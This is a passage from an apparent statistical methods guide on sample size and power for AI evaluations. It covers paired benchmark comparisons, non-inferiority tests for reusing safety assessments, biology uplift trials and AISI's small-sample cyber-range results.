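The evaluator has to estimate D before the study. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, published the counts for the ten highest-scoring models on one leaderboard's version of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. Each model was compared with the next one down. Those counts imply disagreement rates from 0.4% to 26%. Three pairs of models with "calme" in their names, presumably closely related, disagreed on 3% of questions or fewer. The rate was 24% to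 26% for three pairs of apparently unrelated models, although their scores differed by less than 7 points. A new release built on its predecessor might resemble either group, so an evaluator without data should plan for the higher rates.

A pilot on a different sample of items is a good source of data on how often the models disagree. Card, Henderson and colleagues calculated how often each pair of models submitted to SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark, agreed, and found a correlation of 0.99 between the rates on the validation set and the test set. Old results for the predecessor are less helpful unless they include its answer to each item. The pilot should also use the planned number of attempts. In Miller's illustration, a model run twice on the same items would disagree with itself on a third of them, so a high D may reflect inconsistency that repeated attempts would average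 out.

All this relies on the normal approximation, which Bowyer and colleagues warn against in small evaluations. If there are few disagreements, the evaluator can use an exact test, which calculates the probability that a fair coin would split them at least as unevenly. Five disagreements that all favour B give a p-value of 0.0625, and six give 0.031. Fewer than six disagreements therefore cannot produce a significant result at the 5% level.

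*Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) reports this limit in comparisons of methods for checking a model's answers. On 60 tasks, six disagreements are 10%, so no observed difference below 10 points could be significant. The minimum detectable effect with 80% power would be about 13 points, even if every disagreement favoured the same method. In one set of tasks, the baseline made only four errors, so a method that only corrected errors could not have reached significance even by correcting all four. Similarly, when comparing two models, if the older model fails fewer than six items, no successor can be shown to be better. The evaluator can check this by counting the older model's failures before running the new one.

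### Underpowered comparisons in practice

In 2020, Card, Henderson and colleagues extended the criticism of low statistical power to language research in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. They estimated minimum detectable effects for GLUE, then a standard collection of language tasks, from the typical overlap between leading models. For the GLUE task MRPC, which has 1,725 test items, the minimum detectable effect was 1.6 points, but papers that claimed a new best result improved on their baselines by only 0.6 points on average. They predicted that just 46% of the published comparisons they examined had adequate power, and suggested that researchers consider retiring the smallest test sets.

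Studies that used human ratings also had low statistical power. The most common design at a 2019 conference had three people rate each of 100 items. Under the higher-variance of two sets of assumptions, this design could reliably detect only differences of at least about a fifth of the rating scale. *How Many Samples Do We Need?* (Basile, Sarvazyan and González, 2026) still describes many language evaluations as underpowered.

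In a paper accepted to a 2026 workshop on hypothesis testing at the machine-learning conference ICML, Kotawala warns about a shortcut for evaluators who have only an unpaired sample-size calculator. The shortcut multiplies the calculator's answer by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two models' results. For rates of 65% and 60% with ρ = 0.3, it gives 736 × 0.7 = 515 items, but the correct paired sample is 1,028. The result is too small because the 736 allows for the variance of only one model, while the difference between two models has the variance of both. With 515 items, the evaluation would have about 51% power instead of the intended 80%.

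Kotawala calls the shortcut common in the conference listing, but the paper does not establish how often it has affected published evaluations. The paper attributes the figure of 736 to a textbook formula, the program G*Power and the R package pwr. That is surprising, because an unpaired comparison at these rates needs about 1,470 items per model, and a calculator should return that number. Evaluators can check their own tool by entering 65% and 60%. If it returns about 1,470, they can safely multiply the result by 1 − ρ.

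Kotawala also asks whether leaderboards are large enough for the rankings they display. A pair of models is "unresolved" if the benchmark has too few items to detect a true difference as large as the observed one with 80% power. Four of the 9 adjacent pairs in the MMLU-Pro top ten are unresolved, even with 12,032 items. Three of these differences are not significant at the 5% level. The fourth, between the eighth and ninth models, has a p-value of 0.007, but the pair is unresolved because a gap of that size would need 13,086 items. For a single pair, being resolved is equivalent to having a p-value below about 0.005, so the criterion adds no information beyond the p-value, as Kotawala acknowledges.

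A benchmark designer learns more from the minimum detectable effect, which doesn't depend on the observed gap. On MMLU-Pro, this effect varies with how often the two models disagree. With 12,032 independent items, it is about 1.3 points for the pair that disagreed most and 0.2 points for the pair that disagreed least.

When Kotawala treats the 14 subjects as clusters, 6 of the 9 pairs are unresolved. The fourth model leads the fifth by 6.6 points, but the lead comes mostly from certain subjects, so clustering raises the required sample from 433 questions to 13,621. This correction is appropriate if the 14 subjects represent a wider range of subjects, but it overstates the uncertainty of a claim about these 14 alone. The number of unresolved pairs also depends on how the questions are grouped. Splitting each subject in half leaves 5 pairs unresolved, and grouping by difficulty leaves all 9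 unresolved.

### Many comparisons at once

Ten models can be compared in 45 pairs. If the models were all equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce two or three false positives on average. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, which keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%. *Holm's method* gives the same guarantee with more power. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of comparisons, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

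The evaluator can plan for either method by using the Bonferroni significance level in the power formula, though this is slightly cautious for Holm. For a 3-point difference at 20% disagreement, the required sample size rises as follows.

| Comparisons | Level for each | Items for 80% power per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | about 1,740 |
| 3 | 1.67% | about 2,320 |
| 9 | 0.56% | about 2,890 |
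| 45 | 0.11% | about 3,720 |

Going from one comparison to 45 only slightly more than doubles the number of items needed. Still, correcting for comparisons that nobody will use wastes items. A developer who cares only about how a new model compares with its predecessor should name that comparison in advance and test it at the 5% level.

Whether a developer needs to correct for multiple comparisons depends on its claim. If it claims that its model beats *at least one* of three rivals, it needs the correction, because a false positive in any of the three tests could lead to a false claim. If it claims that its model beats *all* three, every test has to succeed, so testing each at 5% already limits the risk of a false claim to 5%. But requiring every test to succeed lowers the overall power. Three independent tests with 80% power each all succeed only 51% of the time, and raising that to 80%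 would take about 93% power per test.

Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, shows that the correction can change which gaps are significant. Meta's report on Llama 3 gives scores for nine models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions. After a Holm correction for all 36 pairs, 3 of the 8 gaps between neighbouring models are not significant. The smallest of these is 0.8 points, between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All three gaps have corrected p-values of 0.065, but without the correction each would have a p-value below 0.03 by the normal formula.

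The result depends just as much on missing data, because only the total scores were public and Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test. Chandrahas says that a paired test could only have found fewer non-significant gaps. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o disagreed on 10% of the questions, a paired test of their 0.8-point gap would give a p-value of about 0.003, small enough to remain significant after the correction. A developer that publishes item-level results lets others use the more powerful paired test without running more items.

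Evaluators who test repeatedly as a leaderboard adds models, and stop when a result looks good, will produce extra false positives. Kotawala finds that a test valid at every stopping point requires about 2.15 times as many MMLU-Pro items as a single planned test, so evaluators should fix the sample and test once when they can.

### "No more capable than its predecessor"

A developer may want to reuse an earlier model's safety assessment on the grounds that the new model is no more capable. A non-significant difference does not support this claim. If two models are compared on the same 200 items and disagree on 20% of them, a new model that is truly 3 points better will show no significant improvement in 84% of studies. If a non-significant difference were accepted as evidence, running fewer items would make it easier to pass, as with thresholds.

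The developer can again solve this by reversing the burden of proof. The developer first states a *margin*, the smallest increase in capability that would matter, and then tests the null hypothesis that the new model exceeds its predecessor by at least that much. The margin can't be zero, because if the two models are equally capable, the new one will pass a test for an increase of zero or more only 5% of the time, however many items the evaluation has.

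In a *non-inferiority test*, the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis in one direction only. The name comes from medicine, where "inferior" means a less effective treatment, but here it means a more dangerous model. The new model passes at the 5% level if the upper end of the 90% interval for its improvement lies below the margin. An *equivalence test*, often called TOST for "two one-sided tests", also requires the lower end to lie above minus the margin.

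When the models are in truth equally capable, V equals D. With m for the margin, the sample sizes for 80% power are

non-inferiority: n = (1.645 + 0.842)²D/m²

equivalence: n = (1.645 + 1.282)²D/m².

An equivalence test uses 1.282 in place of 0.842 because an unlucky result in either direction fails the test, so the 20% chance of failure is split evenly between the two directions. At 20% disagreement and a 3-point margin, the test needs 8.564 × 0.20/0.03², or about 1,900 items. The models would disagree on about 380 of them, and the test would succeed if their scores differed by at most 25 items. The table compares the designs discussed so far.

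| Aim | Items at 20% disagreement | Items at 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the difference to within 3 points | 850 | 423 |
| Show that the new model is less than 3 points better | 1,374 | 687 |
| Detect a 3-point difference | 1,736 | 864 |
| Show that the models are within 3 points of each other | 1,903 | 952 |

The 850-item design is especially poor at showing equivalence. If the models are equally capable, it has only about a 24% chance of establishing that they are within 3 points of each other.

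"No more capable" is a claim about one direction, so a developer needs only a non-inferiority test, not an equivalence test. An equivalence test suits a developer who wants to treat two models as interchangeable, for example after compressing one to make it cheaper to run. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) uses this design to calculate how many items benchmarks would need to certify compressed models to within 2 points. At 20% disagreement, they would need about 4,280 items.

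According to that paper, such figures are lower bounds because they assume no true difference. If the new model is 1 point better, it is only 2 points from a 3-point margin, and a non-inferiority test needs about 3,090 items for 80% power. If it is 2 points better, the test needs about 12,300. New models usually improve at least a little, so a developer who expects to pass with 1,374 items is probably optimistic.

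Published margins tend to come from convention or the measuring instrument. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because that is about a fifth of a standard deviation. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 points and also reports results for 3 and 7. *NOLLI* (2026), which compares models' performance on puzzles in Korean and English, uses 10 points to match the tolerance of its difficulty bands. It found significant differences between the languages for four models, of at most 4.8 points, but still concluded that these models performed equivalently in both. A model with a 4.8-point difference could not have passed with a 3-point margin.

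Those margins may be reasonable for translation and puzzles, where a small difference isn't dangerous. A developer reusing a safety assessment needs a margin based on harm, such as the increase in success at hacking tasks that would warrant stronger safeguards. Reporting the result at several margins, as in the study of response drift, lets readers who disagree apply their own. But before seeing the data, the developer should state which margin will decide whether the assessment can be reused.

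Small margins can also add up. If five successive releases each pass a test with a 3-point margin against the previous model, the fifth could be almost 15 points more capable than the model the first was tested against. To prevent this, the developer can compare each new model with the last one that received a full safety assessment.

### When the size of the difference matters

Power alone does not justify a sample size when the developer's response depends on how large the improvement is, as it often does. A 1-point gain in a dangerous capability might require only a note in the system card, while a 5-point gain might require a new round of safety testing. The 1,736-item design detects a 3-point difference with 80% power, but if the observed difference is 3 points, the 95% interval runs from 0.9 to 5.1. The developer would then know that the new model is better, but not which response is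 appropriate.

The quantitative backdrop that Higgs and Amrhein recommend can be used to set a target width. Suppose the developer regards gains below 2 points as negligible and gains above 5 as serious. These regions are 3 points apart, so an interval with a half-width below 1.5 points can't overlap both. If the models disagree on 20% of items, that takes about 3,400 items. Power to detect a 3-point difference is then about 97%, so the width target determines the sample size.

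## Uplift trials with human participants

An uplift trial measures how much an AI model adds to what people can already do, by comparing people who work with the model to people who work without it. The formulas for comparing two models on separate items still apply, with each person in place of an item. But participants cost far more than benchmark items, are fewer in number, and differ widely in skill and effort.

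Most trials are therefore small. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers about 16 uplift studies. The studies ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. A trial with 110 people in two equal arms has 80% power to detect a rise in the success rate from 50% to 75%, and less power to detect a smaller rise.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves uplift studies out of its guidance on automated evaluation and refers evaluators to RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025). That document compiles practices from statistics, psychology, economics, biology and other fields, and groups them into design, implementation, execution and documentation stages. Researchers choose a sample size at the design stage, but events during execution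 can make it inadequate.

### How one trial set its sample size

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory biology. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and leading AI models. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The primary outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and production of a harmless virus.

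The researchers based the sample size on pilot simulations, in which they assumed success rates of 53%, 58.5% and 42% on the three tasks for the internet arm. After allowing for some correlation between tasks, they expected 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the LLM arm to complete the sequence. A one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 75 people per arm to detect that difference with 90% power. They aimed for 160 participants to allow for dropouts, and enrolled 153.

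The calculation is sound, but the assumed rates were much too high. Only 5 of the 76 people in the internet arm (6.6%) and 4 of the 77 in the LLM arm (5.2%) completed the sequence, and the difference was not significant. The published results imply that about 18% of the internet arm succeeded at cloning and 12% at virus production. When an outcome requires several successes, overestimates for the separate tasks multiply. Experts and superforecasters in a companion study came closer, predicting that 12% of the internet arm and 27% of the LLM arm would complete the sequence. Planning with their figures would have required 118 people per arm.

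Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots, but even a pilot of 30 people might not have exposed the problem. If two of the 30 had completed the sequence, the 95% Wilson interval would have run from 2% to 21%, which includes the planned 18.8%. Recruiting in two waves would let researchers revise the sample size using the first wave's overall success rate. But the second wave may use different models. Even within this trial's eight weeks, participants gained access to two new ones.

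Dropouts reduced power further. Twenty-five participants left early or attended too few sessions, and only four had completed the cell culture task. Hong and colleagues rightly kept all 25 in the main analysis, because removing them could have made the arms differ in ways that random assignment had prevented. But if 16% of each arm drops out without succeeding, the difference between the arms shrinks by 16%. Making up for that takes about 43% more participants, compared with the 20% needed to replace the people who left.

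### What 76 people per arm can detect

Suppose 6.6% of people succeed without AI. With a two-sided 5% test and 80% power, detecting a rise to 22.1% takes

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.221 × 0.779)/0.155² ≈ 76 per arm.

A trial of this size can therefore reliably detect only a rise to about 22%, more than three times the baseline. Because successes were rare, Hong and colleagues replaced their planned test with a one-sided Fisher's exact test, which has 80% power to detect a rise to about 21%. At a stricter significance level of 0.5%, a two-sided test would need a rise to about 28%.

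After the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that it had 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. (The odds are the number of successes per failure, so from a 6.6% baseline these ratios correspond to success rates of about 12% and 17%.) Calculating power after a study is legitimate here because they combined the observed baseline with hypothetical effects rather than the observed effect. But their figures look too high for Fisher's exact test, since a direct calculation gives about 24% and 59%. By either estimate, the trial would probably have missed a doubling of the odds.

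### Percentage points and ratios

The ordinary interval for a difference is unreliable with only nine successes. Newcombe's method, which Hong and colleagues used, combines the Wilson intervals of the two arms. These run from 2.0% to 12.6% for the LLM arm and from 2.8% to 14.5% for the internet arm. In percentage points, the ends of the interval for the difference are

lower: −1.4 − √((5.2 − 2.0)² + (14.5 − 6.6)²) ≈ −9.9

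upper: −1.4 + √((12.6 − 5.2)² + (6.6 − 2.8)²) ≈ +6.9.

This is informative because it excludes the 21.6-point increase the researchers had planned for. The ratio of the two success rates, estimated from the same nine successes, is much less certain. It is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI access might therefore have cut the success rate by about three quarters, or it might have more than doubled it. The planned increase, from 18.8% to 40.4%, was a ratio of 2.15, which this interval does not exclude.

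Rare outcomes often produce this pattern, because a large ratio can correspond to a small difference in percentage points. If nobody in either arm had succeeded, Newcombe's interval would exclude an increase of more than 4.8 points, but the trial would provide no information about the ratio.

The difference in percentage points is the right measure for predicting how many more novices would succeed in a laboratory like this one. But safety decisions usually concern other settings, where the success rate without AI might be one in a thousand. An increase of 6.9 points has little meaning there, while doubling the success rate would double the number of successes. A ratio may not carry over to a new setting either, but it is more likely to than a difference in points, so the upper limit of 6.9 points should not reassure a developer much.

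Hong and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model to the results of all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence. They estimated that AI access multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability if the model and its starting assumptions are right. The upper limit matches that of the earlier ratio only by coincidence. The researchers devised this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded. The estimate applies to single tasks. If AI access multiplied the success rate by 1.42 on each of three independent tasks, it would multiply the rate of completing all three by almost 2.9.

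### Choosing a commoner outcome

The cell culture results come from the same 153 people, so they show how much a more common outcome can help. The last row of the table assumes a two-sided 5% test.

| | Core sequence | Cell culture |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, internet only | 6.6% | 55.3% |
| Success rate, internet and LLMs | 5.2% | 68.8% |
| Difference (95% interval) | −1.4 points (−9.9 to 6.9) | 13.6 points (−1.8 to 28.1) |
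| Ratio (95% interval) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Rise detectable with 80% power | to 22%, or 3.4-fold | to 76%, or 1.4-fold |

Cell culture gives a wider interval in percentage points but a much narrower one for the ratio. It is a less relevant outcome, though, because someone who can keep cells alive may be unable to do the rest of the work, and in this trial the LLM arm did slightly worse than the internet arm at cloning. Researchers also have to choose the main outcome beforehand. It would be misleading to make cell culture the main result afterwards because it came closest to significance (p = 0.059).

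### Scoring partial progress

Instead of recording only success or failure, researchers can record how far each person got. For outcomes with ordered steps, the approximate sample size per arm is

n = 6(z_α/2 + z_β)²/[(ln OR)²(1 − Σs³)],

where OR is the odds ratio for getting further, assumed equal at every step, and s is the share of all participants who finish at each step. With six equally common finishing points, detecting an odds ratio of 2 with 80% power takes about 100 people per arm. Counting only completions, with a 6.6% baseline, takes about 400.

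Measuring progress in steps reduces the required sample size less when the steps are unevenly spaced. Hong and colleagues preregistered a milestone for each task, but the milestones came so late that they did little to distinguish participants who had made early progress from those who had made none. In a finer, exploratory analysis, the LLM arm was ahead at 21 of 22 steps. The exception was completion of the cloning task, so a model can help people get further without helping them finish. Some of the progress is weak evidence of ability, since the first step in each task was the participant's own report of having started.

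### Giving each person several tasks

Differences in participants' abilities add a lot of noise. In the internet arm, participants who scored one standard deviation higher on reasoning had almost twice the odds of succeeding at cell culture. Giving each person several tasks reduces this noise, but the results are clustered by person, and how much it helps depends on how the researchers assign the AI.

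Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% takes 582 people in total if each does one task. If each person does four tasks, all in the same arm, and 40% of the variance lies between people, the design effect is 2.2 and the trial needs about 320 people. It also needs more than twice as many task attempts, so it saves money only if recruiting and training people costs more than running the tasks. If each person instead does two tasks with AI and two without, differences between people largely cancel, and about 90 people are enough.

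Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, used both designs to study computer-based biology problems. Ten people alternated between working with and without AI, while 47 others typically did one coding task each. The study found a relative effect of 4.16, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The interval extends by a factor of about 1.6 on either side of the estimate, compared with 3.3 for the core sequence in the trial by Hong and colleagues, which had almost three times as many people. But the results for six of the eight sets of problems rest on the ten people who alternated, and asking them more questions would not establish whether they are typical novices. Alternating also fails if people learn from the AI and later use that knowledge when working without it, which is likely with laboratory skills.

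### Using shorter tasks

Researchers can afford far more participants when each takes part for less than an hour. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) reports an online experiment with 393 participants, who each received $4 for about 20 minutes or $8 for about 40. The payments totaled about $2,400. At the same $12 an hour, paying participants to attend the trial by Hong and colleagues would have cost about $270,000, excluding laboratory costs. However, an experiment this short cannot measure what people could achieve with AI over eight weeks.

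The online experiment's researchers recruited 400 people after a power analysis based on pilot and simulated data, with 80% power, a 5% significance level and a "medium effect size". They didn't specify which comparison the analysis covered, although the experiment had eight groups of 39 to 52 people each. A comparison of two groups of 50 can detect a difference of about 0.56 standard deviations, while a comparison of everyone who had enough time with everyone who didn't can detect about 0.28. A post on the World Bank's *Development Impact* blog warns against speaking of "the" power of an experiment, because a study can have high power for one outcome or comparison and low power for another.

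### A width target for the uplift ratio

If a decision depends on the size of the uplift, researchers can plan for the width of the ratio's interval. To estimate the ratio to within a factor of R in either direction, the sample size per arm is

n = 1.96²[(1 − p₁)/p₁ + (1 − p₂)/p₂]/(ln R)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the expected success rates in the two arms. The table sets them equal for the width target, which is the cautious choice if AI access is unlikely to reduce success.

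| Success rate without AI | People per arm to estimate the ratio to within a factor of 1.5 | People per arm to detect a 1.5-fold rise with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 662 | 1,088 |
| 20% | 187 | 291 |
| 55% | 39 | 41 |

At the 6.6% baseline, meeting the width target would take more than eight times as many people as Hong and colleagues enrolled, and almost 200,000 hours of participants' time at that trial's average attendance. Setting a width target doesn't make a rare outcome feasible to study, but it lets researchers estimate the people and time required before the trial starts.

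If a developer has to show that uplift is small, its trial must rule out a particular ratio between the success rates with and without AI, such as a doubling. With a 6.6% baseline success rate and no true uplift, the trial needs about 365 people per arm to have an 80% chance of showing that AI access less than doubles the success rate. With 76 people per arm, the chance is about 31%.

Some laboratory studies are too small for any of these targets and aim to describe how people use AI. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that such studies have no objectively optimal size, but a larger one is more likely to capture important interactions between people and AI. Researchers can still calculate that likelihood. If one novice in ten would use the model in some important way, a study of 10 people has a 65% chance of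 including at least one who does, and a 95% chance requires 29 people.

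## When the budget or the task set fixes the sample size

Often an evaluator knows the sample size before doing any calculation. The budget may cover only 40 items, the experts may have only one week for grading, or only one suitable test environment may exist. The evaluator then uses the sample-size formulas in reverse, starting from n to work out which claims a sample of that size can support.

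### When a limit counts as a reason

*Sample Size Justification* sets out two steps for a study with limited resources. The researcher works out how many observations the available time and money allow, then asks whether that number is worth collecting. The second step is needed because a resource limit explains only why the sample isn't larger. An evaluator who can afford 40 items, for example, can justify running them by showing that they give an interval half-width of about 15 points. The estimate is crude, but it is precise enough to tell a model that usually succeeds from one that usually fails.

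Beribisky, Alter and Cribbie (2025), in *A Multi-faceted Mess*, defend collecting the "maximum sample size feasible" as a planning method in its own right. They require researchers to describe the constraints, including cost, access to participants and risk to them. By contrast, they call it irresponsible to collect as much data as possible with no stopping point. They reviewed 443 power analyses in psychology journals and found almost none that used this approach of collecting the maximum feasible sample alongside the power calculation.

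Bacchetti argues that the expectation that every study will show 80% power pushes researchers to hide the real reason for their sample size. For new topics, he suggests choosing the n that minimises total cost divided by √n, a rule that uses only costs. If a study costs F to set up and c for each observation, this gives n = F/c, so the researcher spends as much on observations as on setting up. An evaluator who paid $20,000 for a test environment in which each attempt costs $100 would run 200 attempts. Bacchetti claims that no larger sample would give better value per dollar. The rule suits exploratory work, but a developer deciding about safeguards also needs to know whether 200 attempts are enough to settle the question.

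### Five questions about ten attempts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model finished in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to finish at all. A later version of the same model finished in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

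*Sample Size Justification* recommends answering five questions when resources fix the sample size. Will anyone later pool the results with other data? Will someone make a decision even if there is little data? What is the smallest result that could be statistically significant? How wide is the confidence interval? Which effects does the study have a good chance of detecting?

Pooling can make a small study useful if the data are public and someone is likely to combine them with similar data. Attempts by the two versions of Mythos Preview can't be pooled to estimate either version's success rate, because the versions are different models. More attempts by the same version under the same conditions could be pooled, provided nobody counts an attempt twice. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports five attempts per model on The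 Last Ones, including five by the later version of Mythos Preview. But it used data that AISI had already collected, so those five may be among the ten, and pooling could count them twice.

Even a few attempts help when someone has to make a decision. Suppose the two versions' true success rates are 30% and 60%, and an official must name the more capable one. By guessing without data, the official would be right half the time. With ten attempts each, the better version succeeds more often in 88% of such studies, ties in 7% and succeeds less often in 5%. If the official tosses a coin after a tie, the decision is right 91% of the time. The decision would be right 65% of the time with one attempt each, and over 99% of the time with 40 each.

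When a decision has to be made with a fixed sample size, Lakens suggests a *compromise power analysis*, which sets both error rates according to how serious each error is. Suppose a developer wants safeguards on a model that finishes half its attempts but not on one that finishes a tenth, and thinks the two equally likely. If the developer runs ten attempts and acts on three or more finishes, they will miss the dangerous model 5.5% of the time and raise a false alarm on the other 7.0% of the time. A conventional 5% test would require four finishes, which reduces false alarms to 1.3% but increases misses to 17%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, three is the better cut-off. If a miss is ten times as bad, the developer should act on two or more finishes.

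On the third question, a significance test can detect only large differences with ten attempts per version. The difference between 3 and 6 finishes has a p-value of 0.37 by Fisher's exact test. The later version would have needed 9 finishes, against the earlier version's 3, to be significantly better at the 5% level, since 8 gives a p-value of 0.07. With three attempts per version, no result could have been significant, even three finishes against none.

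The exact 95% intervals are about 7% to 65% for the first version and 26% to 88% for the later one, so either version might finish a third of the time or well over half the time. Even estimates this imprecise can rule out extremes. The first version almost certainly finishes less than 90% of the time, and the later version almost certainly finishes more than 10% of the time.

With ten attempts per version, the usual formula gives an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 53 points from 30%. With Fisher's test, which is more conservative for so few attempts, the rise would have to be about 65 points, to 95%. Distinguishing 30% from 60% with 80% power would take about 40 attempts per version by the formula and nearly 50 with Fisher's test. AISI's ten attempts per version therefore cannot show whether the later version is more reliable at this task, although the counts suggest that it probably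 is.

### What the ten attempts established

The attempts did show that Mythos Preview can finish the attack. A single finish is enough to support that claim, as long as the scoring is correct, and three leave little doubt. McFadyen and colleagues use a similar standard on benchmarks with many tasks. They count a model as able to do a task only if it succeeds in at least two independent attempts, to rule out a lucky success.

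Ten failures would have been much less informative than three finishes, because a model that finishes one time in ten has a 35% chance of failing all ten attempts. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, failed all ten, which leaves a 95% interval of 0% to 31% for its finish rate. Mythos Preview was the first model seen to finish, but its 3 out of 10 doesn't differ significantly from Opus 4.6's result (p = 0.21), so these counts alone don't prove that Opus 4.6 was less likely to finish.

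More attempts would not have shown what the model could do with more computing power. AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model it tested finished The Last Ones on less than 30 million, so some failures may reflect the limit. With a fixed token budget, a higher limit also means fewer attempts. Ten attempts at 100 million tokens use as many tokens as 40 at 25 million, but those 40 would all have failed. The 95% interval would then have run from 0% to 9%, a precise estimate of the success rate only at a limit too low for any tested model to finish.

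Neither post that reports the counts says why AISI chose ten. AISI comes closest to an explanation in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which discusses a set of narrower tasks. It says the samples were large enough to show that bigger token budgets raise success rates, but "too few to precisely estimate true success rates". This is a good short example of a resource-constrained justification because it states one claim that the sample supports and one that it doesn't.

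Cost probably helped limit the number of attempts. AISI ran three older models on The Last Ones 15 times each up to 10 million tokens, but only 5 times each up to 100 million. Attempts on the narrower tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens, cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Even if an attempt on The Last Ones cost several hundred dollars, a government institute could have afforded 30 more per version. But AISI doesn't give that cost, and limited time with an unreleased model may have mattered more than money.

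### New items or more attempts

The Last Ones is a single task, so AISI could only add attempts. Most evaluators can also add items, and have to divide a budget between the two. Let c_i be the cost of an item, including writing and checking it, and c_a the cost of an attempt, including grading. With K attempts per item, a budget of B pays for

n = B/(c_i + K c_a)

items. Let s_i² be the variance between items and s_a² the attempt noise, the two parts of V that an evaluator can estimate from a pilot. The variance of the final score is

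(s_i² + s_a²/K)(c_i + K c_a)/B.

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, and only two of them depend on K. One is s_i²c_aK, which grows with each extra attempt because the money no longer buys items. The other is s_a²c_i/K, which shrinks as attempts average out the noise. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

K = √(c_i s_a²/(c_a s_i²)).

The budget has dropped out, so a larger budget should buy more items with the same number of attempts on each.

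Suppose an evaluator has $10,000, each item costs $50 and each attempt costs $5. In Miller's illustration, the variance is 1/12 between items and 1/6 from attempt noise. The best number of attempts per item is then √(10 × 2) ≈ 4.5, where 10 is the ratio of item cost to attempt cost and 2 is the ratio of attempt variance to item variance.

| Attempts per item | Items | Total attempts | Half-width |
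|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 181 | 181 | 7.3 points |
| 2 | 166 | 332 | 6.2 points |
| 4 | 142 | 568 | 5.8 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 6.2 points |
| 20 | 66 | 1,320 | 7.3 points |

Twenty attempts per item are no better than one, despite producing seven times as much data. Any number of attempts from two to ten comes within half a point of the best result.

The variances matter more than small errors in K. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured both variances on a code benchmark and found that the variance between attempts at the same problem was 0.28 times the variance between problems, whereas in Miller's illustration it is twice as large. At the measured ratio, repeated attempts become worthwhile once a problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as an attempt. With the prices above, the best K is 1.7. If the total variance is still 0.25, the half-width is 7.3 points with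 one attempt per problem, 7.2 with two and 7.5 with four. The paper's stronger reason for running at least two attempts is that an evaluator with only one per problem can't separate the two variances, and so can't work out how to divide the next budget.

Misjudging prices widens the interval only slightly if it leads to too few attempts per problem. In the paper's example, five attempts are best when a problem costs 88 times as much as an attempt. If problems turn out to cost ten times as much as that, five attempts are too few, and the interval is 1.3% wider than it could have been. If they cost a tenth as much, five attempts are too many, and the interval is 9% wider.

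The same reasoning applies to items that come in groups. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that a team with money for 40 software tasks also chooses how many independent sources to take them from. If each new source costs c_s to set up and each item costs c to add and run once, the best number of items per source is √((c_s/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ), where ρ is the share of variance that lies between sources. For the vulnerability team, with ρ = 0.2, the best number is four vulnerabilities per project if setting up a project costs four times as much as adding a vulnerability. The team may not need a pilot to estimate ρ. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of software tasks, the paper found that public results from a handful of other submissions were enough to plan the evaluation of a typical new one.

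Items already written cost almost nothing to add, so the evaluator should use all of them before repeating any. The rest of the budget then has to go to something other than new items. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compared plans for spending a fixed number of model calls on MMLU questions. A plan that only added questions stopped improving when the questions ran out. A better plan also began by adding questions, which accounted for about 80% of the variance, and then varied the wording of the prompt.

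When the claim concerns only the existing items, the only way to collect more data is to run more attempts, which need not be spread evenly. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes running every question a few times, then dividing the remaining attempts in proportion to how much each question's results varied. Suppose a model always solves a third of the items, always fails another third and is equally inconsistent on each of the rest. Putting all the extra attempts on the inconsistent third would give a score estimate from those attempts with a third of the variance that an even spread would give. But those items are hard to identify from a few attempts. A model with a 90% chance of solving an item succeeds twice in a row 81% of the time, so after two attempts many items look consistent when they aren't. A larger first round, or a minimum number of extra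 attempts on every item, reduces this problem.

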